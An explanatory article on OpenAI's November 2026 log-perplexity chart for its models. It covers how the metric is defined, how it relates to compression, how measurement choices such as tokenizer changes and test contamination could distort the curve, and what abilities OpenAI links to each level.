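# OpenAI's published log-perplexity curve, from GPT-3.5 to November 2026

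## What log-perplexity is and what OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post with the company's internal measurements of how well its language models predict text. It reports each model's log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, where a lower value means better prediction. The measurements cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The curve is nearly flat from 2023 to the end of 2025, then drops steeply in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

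AI companies rarely publish such figures, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In that post, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's curve with its own, twelve days later. OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret without some background, because the whole curve lies between about 1.0 and 0.7, in a unit few people outside the field have used, and describes models in an unfinished state that the public never sees.

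### From raw text to a base model

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token is often a word or part of one, and in code it may be a variable name, a bracket or a run of spaces. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, and two tokenizers will usually split the same file into different numbers of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for one token leaves less for the rest.

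Pretraining, the first stage of training, applies this prediction task to a very large body of text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the process. Developers start with a model whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. They run a passage through the model, compute a loss from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and adjust the weights to make the passage more probable. After many rounds, they have a base model, which continues text. If a user types in a question, the base model may produce an answer or more questions, since both patterns occur in real documents.

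Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot or coding agent through further training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for good answers or finished tasks. Kaplan lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant among the skills this stage teaches. Pretraining loss does not depend on this later training, so the GPT-5.2 point on OpenAI's chart describes the base model underneath GPT-5.2, which people who know only the finished product have not used directly.

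The test text has to be held out, meaning that the developers keep it out of the training data. A model with enough capacity can memorise a file that appears many times in its training data and then give nearly every token in it a probability close to 1. Its loss on that file would be close to zero, but that loss would not measure how well it predicts any other file. When the training data contains test text or near copies of it, researchers call this contamination. On text that is new to the model, a good score has to come from regularities it learned elsewhere.

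### The formula

For a text of $N$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_N$, the definition is:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The term inside the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. The minus sign makes the result positive, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. Cross-entropy loss is another name for the same quantity, and "pretraining loss" is the usual loose term. Perplexity itself is the exponential:

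$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{log-perplexity}}$$

Suppose a programmer's comment reads "compute the average delay", and a model that has seen "compute" has to predict the other three words, each one token. It gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Actual next token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) | Bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| average | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
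| delay | 0.2 | 1.609 | 2.32 |
| Mean of the three | | 0.80 | 1.16 |

The log-perplexity is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.23. Two thirds of the total loss comes from the last word, "delay". If a better model raised the probability of "delay" from 0.2 to 0.4, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.57. Raising "the" from 0.9 to 0.99 would only lower it to 0.77. Once a model has the easy tokens nearly right, any large improvement has to come from the tokens it still predicts badly.

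A perplexity of 2.23 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 2.23 equally likely options. According to DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), Frederick Jelinek and three fellow researchers at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to grade the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. Their field had been measuring difficulty by vocabulary size. Jelinek and his colleagues objected that a thousand-word task is much easier if some of the words nearly always follow certain others, and they wanted a number that accounted for this.

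The same conversion works for OpenAI's values. GPT-3.5, at the top of the curve, has a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.69. The value at the lower end, 0.732, is a perplexity of 2.08. The reciprocal of perplexity is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token, and it rises from 37% to 48%.

Those changes are modest on a single token, but they multiply over a long text. A drop of 0.01 in log-perplexity, barely visible on a chart, makes the correct token about 1% more probable on average. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, this compounds to a factor of $e^{10}$, so the better model gives the whole file a probability about 22,000 times higher. The formula does not measure whether that difference matters to anyone who uses the model.

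A log-perplexity of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. No model can reach zero on real text, because some of the text is unpredictable. For example, a programmer could have named a variable "delay" or "latency", with nothing earlier in the file to determine which. Researchers call the loss due to this unpredictability the irreducible loss. Nobody knows how large it is for OpenAI's code, so it is hard to say how much of the possible improvement the models have already achieved.

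All these conversions assume natural logarithms, which is very probably right. Pachocki treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent metrics, and the standard software for training neural networks computes cross-entropy with natural logs. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also describes OpenAI's values as the average of the negative natural logs of the probabilities, though he writes as an outsider. DoNews converts the values only on the condition that the logs are natural. If the values were in base 2, 0.99 would mean a perplexity of 1.99 and 0.732 a perplexity of 1.66, but the curve would have the same shape and the relative fall from 0.99 to 0.732 would still be 26%.

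### Why prediction and compression are the same task

The last column of the table gives the loss in bits, the same unit used for computer storage. Greene calls $-\log_2 p$ the surprisal of a token, which is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit that token to a receiver who has the same model. A token to which the model gives a probability near 1 takes almost no bits to send, while one with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, like the outcome of a coin toss.

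Arithmetic coding is the standard way to do this in practice. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. In the example, "the" gets an interval of width 0.9. The sender divides that interval the same way among the possible second tokens, and "average" gets half of it, a width of 0.45. "Delay" then gets a fifth of that, or 0.09. Any number inside this last interval identifies the three words, and specifying an interval of width 0.09 takes about $-\log_2 0.09 = 3.47$ bits, which is the sum of the three surprisals. The receiver runs the same model, draws the same intervals, and reads off the words one at a time from where the number falls. Greene notes that over a long text the method comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum.

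Conversely, every compressor contains a predictor. If a compressor uses 3 bits to encode one continuation and 10 to encode another, it has in effect assigned them probabilities of 1 in 8 and 1 in 1,024. Lowering a model's loss therefore makes it a better compressor, even if no one uses it to compress files.

Dividing a natural-log loss by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts it to bits. OpenAI's 0.99 becomes 1.43 bits per token, and 0.732 becomes 1.06. A million tokens of code would compress to about 179 kilobytes at the first rate and about 132 at the second.

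Language models are very good compressors by ordinary standards. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) cites an experiment in which Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, shrank short passages from a large English text collection to a twelfth of their size. That ratio leaves out the model itself, which the receiver also needs and which is far larger than the files anyone would want to send, so the method is impractical for saving disk space. Its use here is theoretical. It gives pretraining loss a concrete meaning that does not depend on anyone's opinion of what a good answer looks like.

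### Pachocki's thesis

Pachocki uses this equivalence to argue that most techniques in modern AI harness "intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a compressor on a very large body of data, although he writes that modern AI resembles older software from a distance, with a separate technique for each ability. If he is right, progress in AI depends mainly on how good the compressor is, which log-perplexity measures.

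Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* had already reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team thought of pretraining as compression. Researchers outside the company have argued since the 1990s that compression and intelligence are closely connected, and some have held that they are the same thing.

DoNews retells an argument from Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor as chief scientist, for why compressing text should require something like intelligence. In a detective novel whose last page reveals the murderer's name, grammar and word frequencies are enough to predict most of the text, but predicting the name well requires having followed the plot, the alibis and the motives. According to the argument, a model trained to lower its loss will therefore end up with some representation of whatever produced the text.

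The argument is a good one, but an average is an awkward way to measure what it describes. The murderer's name is one token in a novel of perhaps 100,000. A model that raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would lower the average loss on the book by about 0.00002, and slightly better predictions of the author's punctuation could easily change the average more. Log-perplexity is mathematically an exact measure of compression, but the step from compression to intelligence depends on whether lower loss has in fact come with greater ability across many models. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss and ability still go together, even though the metric does not test whether a model can complete a task. Kaplan, at a rival company, calls loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

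The word "harness" also assumes that later training mostly releases what the pretrained model already contains. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay from September, Pachocki recalls a mid-2023 project that gave OpenAI confidence in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. He describes that training as "unlocking" a capability of pretrained models. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives the model access to it, while Kaplan uses the verb "teaches". If reinforcement learning mostly releases existing abilities, the base model's loss is a fair guide to the finished system, but the curve misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thinks a measure of pretraining alone is "missing at least half the picture". According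 to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning raises a model's abilities dramatically without lowering its perplexity.

Pachocki still prefers log-perplexity, largely for a practical reason. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks, but the best models soon solve nearly all of the tasks, and a score of 98% cannot rise much further however good the next model is. Log-perplexity on a fixed text does not reach a ceiling so early. According to Cornelißen's account of the argument, it has remained the same measure for years and has reliably signalled new abilities, so Pachocki proposes it as a metric that developers could share. A shared metric would need a fixed text that none of the models were trained on, with a sample large enough to make differences of a few hundredths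 meaningful.

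## Checking the measurement: a small private sample of code

Cotra and Denain describe OpenAI's sample of its own code as a fixed held-out dataset, so all 13 models predicted the same files. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and has measured it on internal code since GPT-3.5.

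OpenAI cautions that the values hold only for this dataset, Cornelißen reports, so they can't be compared directly with numbers that Anthropic or Google measured on other text. OpenAI also says the amount of held-out data is small, according to Mowshowitz. "Small" is vague, since a dataset that is small by pretraining standards could still hold millions of tokens.

The word "fixed" also doesn't specify how old the code is. OpenAI may have set the files aside in 2022, when GPT-3.5 was new, or it may have picked newer files and rerun the old models on them. A model whose training data ends in 2021 will do badly on code that calls libraries released in 2024, so a recent sample would make the early models look worse than they were and the curve steeper.

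### Earlier uses of company code

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used loss on its own codebase to forecast the outcome of a very expensive training run. It trained smaller models by the same method, with up to 10,000 times less computation, measured their final loss on the code, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, $c$ is the irreducible loss, and $a$ and $b$ determine how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it.

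This is decent evidence that loss on company code behaves regularly, since a very noisy measure would not have allowed such a forecast. But the models in that exercise shared a training method, unlike the 13 models on the 2026 curve, which OpenAI built over four years with changes to at least the tokenizer. Such changes can move the loss without affecting how well a model performs.

The 2023 chart is hard to compare with the new one because its unit is "bits per word", and a word is often more than one token. GPT-4's value of about 0.91 on the new curve converts to 1.31 bits per token, which is comparable to a figure in bits per word only if OpenAI used "word" to mean token. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also calls its test set a "convenient, large dataset", whereas OpenAI now describes the held-out data as small. The two test sets may well be different samples of the same codebase.

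By the time of GPT-4.5, the team relied on this kind of test. In its summary of a 2025 discussion among OpenAI staff, Weights & Biases reports that they preferred held-out internal sources, such as the company's monorepo (the single repository that holds most of its code), over public benchmarks. Public benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because models train on a large part of the internet.

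OpenAI ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software engineering tasks that the industry had used widely since August 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped the benchmark partly because its tests were flawed and partly because of contamination, which it examined in models from three companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some material from BIG-bench, an older public benchmark, still ended up in GPT-4's training data even though every file contained a marker string so that developers could filter it out.

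Private code avoids most of this trouble because web crawlers never find it. It is also plentiful, and OpenAI does not need anyone's permission to use it. However, nobody outside the company can inspect the sample or repeat the measurement.

### What a code-only test leaves out

A sample of one company's code contains little prose beyond comments and documentation. It has hardly any history, law or medicine, and probably few human languages other than English. The code itself also covers a narrow range, because an AI company's repository will have far more training scripts and web services than accounting software or firmware for washing machines.

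Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma to address this weakness. They did not want to assume that perplexity on one kind of text extrapolates to others, so Paloma measures how well a model predicts text from 546 domains of English and code, including the 100 largest communities on Reddit.

Some older figures show how wrong that assumption can be. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper introducing Gopher, compares that model with OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic. The values below are in bits per byte, and lower is better.

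| Test text | Gopher | Jurassic | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.712 | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.975 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.09 | 0.857 | 0.946 |

Gopher is clearly the best of the three models on books and the worst on chat logs. If DeepMind had tracked its progress on chat logs alone, it might have concluded that its new model was a step backwards. GPT-3 is ahead of Jurassic on books but behind it on the other three kinds of text.

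Some evidence, however, suggests that code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general across recent models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov related the perplexity of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The results hardly depended on whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. Ivanov is unsure whether his main result carries over to closed models like OpenAI's.

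The code sample would be a worse stand-in for general text if OpenAI changed the share of code in its training data. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work "like figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". If a developer doubled the share of code and kept the total amount of data constant, the next model would predict code better and would probably predict novels and news slightly worse. A test that contains only code would measure just the improvement, so it would exaggerate general progress, and the effect could appear abruptly from one model to the next. Developers have a reason to make this change because coding agents are now a large business.

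### Leaks and model-written code

OpenAI can keep a file out of training and still train on very similar code. Companies publish parts of their code, and OpenAI's tokenizer, for example, is available in the open-source library TikToken, according to its documentation for the open-weight gpt-oss models. If the held-out sample includes internal files that resemble TikToken or another public project, a model could predict long stretches of them from memory. Engineers also copy standard solutions from public sources, and former employees write similar code elsewhere.

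Leakage of this kind lowers the loss, and it tends to grow with time because later models train on newer and usually larger collections of text, which tend to contain more code resembling the sample. It would therefore tilt the curve downward. But it could explain a sudden fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had added a lot of closely related code to its training data at about that time, for example by starting to train on other parts of its own repository.

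A developer can look for leaks by counting how many long runs of words in the test text also occur in the training data. In *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind accepted a collection of Wall Street Journal articles from the 1990s as a test set because it shared few long runs with the training data, probably due to the articles' age. But this check misses near copies. If an engineer renames the variables in a public function, few long runs will match, but a model trained on the original will still predict the copy well.

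Code written by earlier models can also distort the measurement, in a direction that depends on the age of the sample. If OpenAI took the files from a recent state of its repository, an AI model probably wrote part of them. Newer models train on much more AI-written code and may be closely related to the model that wrote the files, so their loss would fall partly because they had learned to imitate its style. If the files date from before 2022, they contain almost no AI-written code. Training on such code might then even raise the loss a little, because the human coding habits in the old files have become rarer in the training data.

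### Sample size and unfinished training

Ordinary statistics gives a rough estimate of the error due to the sample's small size. A good model's loss is near zero on most tokens and very high on a few, so the spread around an average of 0.9 is wide. If the standard deviation is 1.5 per token, the standard error of the average over $N$ tokens is $1.5/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.015 for 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 for a million.

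Comparisons between two models are more precise than this, because both models predict the same files. An unusually hard passage raises both scores, and most of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the per-token difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average difference over 10,000 tokens is 0.005. Neighbouring tokens in a file are not independent, so it would be prudent to triple that to about 0.015.

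Even with such a tiny sample, chance could not produce the 2026 drop in loss. The loss fell by roughly 0.17 from the flat stretch to the bottom of the curve, more than ten times the cautious error estimate. But chance could easily reorder the models within the flat stretch. The Rupture Brief gives GPT-4o a loss of about 0.904, which differs from GPT-4's by 0.006, and that gap means very little unless the sample is much larger than 10,000 tokens.

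These formulas are for a random sample of the code that matters. But a small sample may come from only a few projects, and adding more tokens from those projects would not make it more representative. If half the sample were configuration files in one format, a model that mastered that format would show a large drop in loss from a minor skill.

OpenAI also has to test the models at the same stage of training. During pretraining, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Towards the end of the run, they usually make smaller adjustments to the weights, which makes the loss drop noticeably within a short time. Many also switch to a larger share of code, mathematics and carefully selected text for this final phase. A checkpoint from after this phase will have a lower loss on code than one from before it, even within the same run. If OpenAI's older values come from checkpoints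 before this phase and its newer ones from checkpoints after it, the curve exaggerates the improvement. In the opposite case, the curve understates it.

### The change of tokenizer

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens, and the model predicts the file with a log-perplexity of 0.90. The total loss is 300 × 0.90 = 270 nats (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A second model's tokenizer has longer tokens in its vocabulary and splits the same file into 250. If this model predicts the file equally well, giving the whole file the same probability, its total loss is also 270 nats, but its log-perplexity is 270/250 = 1.08.

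| | First tokenizer | Second tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 300 | 250 |
| Total loss (nats) | 270 | 270 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Loss per byte | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The second model looks worse by 0.18, more than two thirds of the drop in OpenAI's curve from GPT-3.5 to its lowest value. Its predictions are no worse, but it makes fewer of them, and each is harder because it covers more text.

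Dividing by bytes removes the problem, because the number of bytes in a file is the same whichever tokenizer reads it:

$$\text{loss per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \text{log-perplexity}$$

Researchers who compare models from different developers have done this for years. *Scaling Language Models* gives the Gopher figures above in bits per byte so that it can compare three companies' models in one table. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tests models from several developers on the same passages of recent text and divides each model's total loss by the number of bytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, at 0.334 nats per byte.

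That comparison also fixes how much preceding text each model may use, which per-byte units do not. A model that sees 100,000 tokens of surrounding code can look up how an earlier file defined a function, while a model that sees 4,000 often has to guess. If OpenAI let each model use as much context as it could handle, some of the improvement since GPT-3.5 comes from longer context. Converting to bytes does not remove the effect of memorisation either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* cautions that a lower loss on a different body of text does not by itself establish that a model has memorised less.

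OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period the curve covers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o, released in 2024, switched to o200k, which has about twice as many. Both are built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so a larger vocabulary contains more long pieces and usually encodes the same text in fewer tokens. Much of the added vocabulary probably went to languages other than English, for which the older tokenizer used more tokens than necessary, and code may need only a few percent fewer tokens.

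A difference of a few percent would still matter. Suppose o200k splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens than cl100k does. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be 0.859 per cl100k token, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. An uncorrected change of tokenizer would therefore make progress from 2023 to 2025 look slower than it was.

It would also exaggerate the contrast with 2026. In Cotra and Denain's fit, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. An additional drop of 0.045, spread over the three and a quarter years before the break, would raise the earlier rate to about 0.036, and the later rate would shrink by 5%, to 0.148. The loss would then fall about four times as fast after the break as before it, instead of seven times. This calculation is rough and the 5% is assumed, but the ratio is sensitive to small corrections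 because the earlier rate is close to zero.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's published values already include a correction, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that they may not. On the related problem of comparing companies, David Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would look better per token for that reason alone. Manheim reports that Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that adjusting for this was not hard. They are right, since the adjustment only requires counting the tokens and the bytes. But their reply was about a possible future limit, and it does not establish whether OpenAI corrected the 13 values on its chart.

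### Toby Ord's objection

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and existential risk, is concerned that the curve's flat stretch and sudden fall are artefacts of how OpenAI measured the models. Mowshowitz, who reports the concern, doubts that Ord is right. He accepts that it is possible, and mentions the small amount of held-out data in the same sentence.

The sample's small size is probably the lesser concern, because the fall in loss is large compared with any plausible sampling error. A change of tokenizer is a better candidate for explaining the flat stretch, but it cannot easily explain the fall. To lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.732 without better prediction, a new tokenizer would have to split the same code into about 23% more tokens, and the last change produced fewer. A new tokenizer would also have caused a single drop, whereas Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing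 an improvement that began with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2 to a further internal model.

A shift towards code in the training data is harder to rule out, since OpenAI could have made it gradually over those same models. In that case the fall would be real for code and smaller for everything else. Anthropic's curve can't rule this out either, because it was also measured on a company's own code, and its units are not comparable with OpenAI's. Measuring the same 13 models' loss per byte on a held-out sample of ordinary prose would test Ord's objection much better.

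## Reading the thirteen models on the curve

OpenAI's chart has 14 points. Thirteen are the base models behind released products, and the last is an internal model that OpenAI had not released or named when it published the chart. The values below come from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news article that copies every point and the short labels OpenAI put next to five of them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's reply, gives the same values for the five points it mentions.

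| Date on chart | Model | Log-perplexity | Change from previous point | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | | fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | −0.073 | does better if it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | −0.004 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | −0.005 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | −0.028 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | +0.026 | |
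| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | −0.009 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | −0.005 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | −0.017 | useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | −0.023 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | −0.020 | cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | −0.045 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | −0.022 | solved a Millennium Prize problem |
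| November 2026 | internal model | 0.732 | −0.029 | |

### The early drop and the flat stretch

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is the largest on the chart. Perplexity fell from 2.68 to 2.49, a drop of 0.073 in log-perplexity in a year. Because GPT-3.5 is the first point, outsiders can't tell whether a drop of that size was normal at the time or whether GPT-4 was an unusually big jump.

Over the next 33 months, the loss fell by only 0.025, from GPT-4's 0.913 to GPT-5.2's 0.888. More than half of that fall, 0.014, came after April 2025, so the curve may have started to bend a little before 2026. But a change that small could be due to chance if the sample is very small.

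Users saw a lot of progress during these years, including the first reasoning models. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training (everything that happens after pretraining) and in the shift to reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. That seems right about the models' capabilities, but it leaves out their cost.

If OpenAI builds a smaller base model that predicts text as well as the old one, the chart shows no progress, even though the new model is much cheaper to run. Launch prices suggest OpenAI made a lot of this kind of progress. It charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in 2023, $5 for GPT-4o in 2024 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, while the loss fell from 0.913 to 0.902. Prices also depend on hardware, competition and profit margins, though thinner margins alone are unlikely to explain a fifteenfold cut.

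Some evidence suggests that this was deliberate. *The Open Road* (2025) reposts a summary of a November 2025 interview with Łukasz Kaiser, an OpenAI researcher. According to the summary, OpenAI devoted all its computing power to training around the time of GPT-4, then had to move much of it to serving users once ChatGPT became popular. For economic reasons, it turned to more efficient models that could do the same things. The summary is a stranger's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence, but it predates the chart by a year and fits the flat stretch well.

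Cheaper models are also largely missing from the chart. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, released in September 2026, has no point. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, puts its cost at $0.72 per test task, against $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, for nearly the same overall score. OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1 Sol's loss, so the saving could come from a better small base model, later training, or both.

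### GPT-4.5, the exception

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876. That is 0.028 below GPT-4o, a bigger improvement than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz attributes the improvement to the model's larger size, and OpenAI's price of $75 per million input tokens also suggests a larger model. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was far cheaper and had a loss of 0.902.

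No other released model on the chart got below 0.876 until GPT-5.3-Codex, a year after GPT-4.5. So OpenAI could already reach a lower loss in early 2025, but apparently not at a price that suited its main products. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are 0.028 apart, as far as GPT-4.5 is from GPT-4o, so Mowshowitz is speaking loosely when he writes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score similarly. GPT-5.3-Codex is much closer to GPT-4.5.

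### Products that share a base model

Four points have two product names each. GPT-4o, a chatbot, and o1, a reasoning model, share one value because later training does not affect pretraining loss.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses are almost the same, and attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is cleaner, because OpenAI plots o3 with GPT-4.1, and o3's base model may differ from GPT-4o's in other ways.

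Nearly equal values are weaker evidence of a shared base model than a shared point on the curve is. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o differ by only 0.005, but they use different tokenizers, so they can't have the same base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 differ by only 0.002 and use the same tokenizer. OpenAI may have continued training an existing model on newer text, or trained a new one that predicts code about equally well. The loss values are consistent with either explanation.

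### The fall from GPT-5.3 onward

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.127 in 11 months, five times as much as in the previous 33 months. Each new point was at least 0.017 lower than the last, and the internal model was another 0.029 lower.

The start of the fall looks less dramatic if you track the lowest loss so far. GPT-5.3-Codex was only 0.005 below GPT-4.5, so the first clear record low was GPT-5.5's 0.848 in April 2026.

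The largest step of the year, 0.045, separates GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, released two months later. Part of it may reflect a move to a more expensive class of model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released a cheaper GPT-6 Sol the same month but did not plot it. If the price difference reflects size, GPT-6 Sol's log-perplexity would help show how much of the step came from better pretraining and how much from a bigger model.

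Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks Astra first in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, despite Astra's lower loss on code.

### What the dates mean

Raschka describes the horizontal axis as "release or evaluation date". The evaluation date presumably applies to the internal model, which has no release date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham show that model separately and leave it out of their fit. This is sensible, because the other models' dates come after later training and safety testing.

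Release can come long after pretraining. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. When two products share a point, it is plotted at the earlier one's release date, so o1 appears at May 2024 although OpenAI first released a version of it that September.

A constant delay between the end of training and release would shift the whole curve without changing its shape, but a shrinking delay would make the recent fall look steeper than it was. Suppose GPT-5.2 was released seven months after its training ended, like GPT-4, and GPT-6.2 Astra only two months after. Their training would then have ended 16 months apart instead of 11, and the rate of fall between them would drop from 0.139 a year to 0.095. That would still be about ten times the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

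Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. On that chart, a model that improved only because OpenAI used more computation would stay on the old trend line, while a model with better training methods would fall below it.

### Abilities at each level

Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. In Cornelißen's account, fluent conversation came with GPT-3.5, at a loss of 0.99. Usable chain-of-thought reasoning, the starting point for the later reasoning models, came with GPT-4, at 0.91. Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics came with models below 0.8. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to mathematics problems that had long been open appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

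The levels are less distinct than this list suggests. GPT-4 did better when it reasoned before answering, but o1, the product that made full use of this, came out 18 months later with almost the same loss. So 0.91 is at best the level at which reasoning models became possible.

OpenAI's programming label has a similar problem. OpenAI gives it to GPT-5.3-Codex, at 0.871, but not to GPT-4.5, which reached 0.876 a year earlier. A difference of 0.005 is unlikely to separate a useful programmer from a poor one, so later training probably accounts for much of the improvement. Similarly, Ivanov finds that open-weight models keep gaining ability at a fixed perplexity, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improve overall.

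The cybersecurity label does not quite match the text, because it is on GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.828, above the 0.8 in Cornelißen's summary. At launch, OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity, but a company could say that of most new flagship models.

Mathematics is the most impressive case, though its threshold is also unclear. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model, at 0.783, with already helping to solve long-standing open problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's label on the chart mentions a Millennium Prize problem without naming it. 日本時事新聞 points to OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that it had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, with a smooth external force. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents running on an internal model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra. If that is the problem on the label, the ability existed at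 least two months before its date on the chart.

### The window from 0.68 to 0.70

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once models enter a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what these will be, and thinks that nobody may be testing for them yet. He also thinks pretraining research could conceivably see an avalanche of advances like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027.

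The internal model needs a further drop of 0.032 to enter this window at 0.70, which is less than the single step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. At the average pace between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, that would take just under three months, and reaching 0.68 would take about four and a half. If that pace holds, an internal model could enter the window in early 2027, with a public release some time later.

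The window includes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. At that value, perplexity is exactly 2 and each token takes one bit on average. There is no reason to expect a sudden change there, because a different tokenizer would shift a model's log-perplexity.

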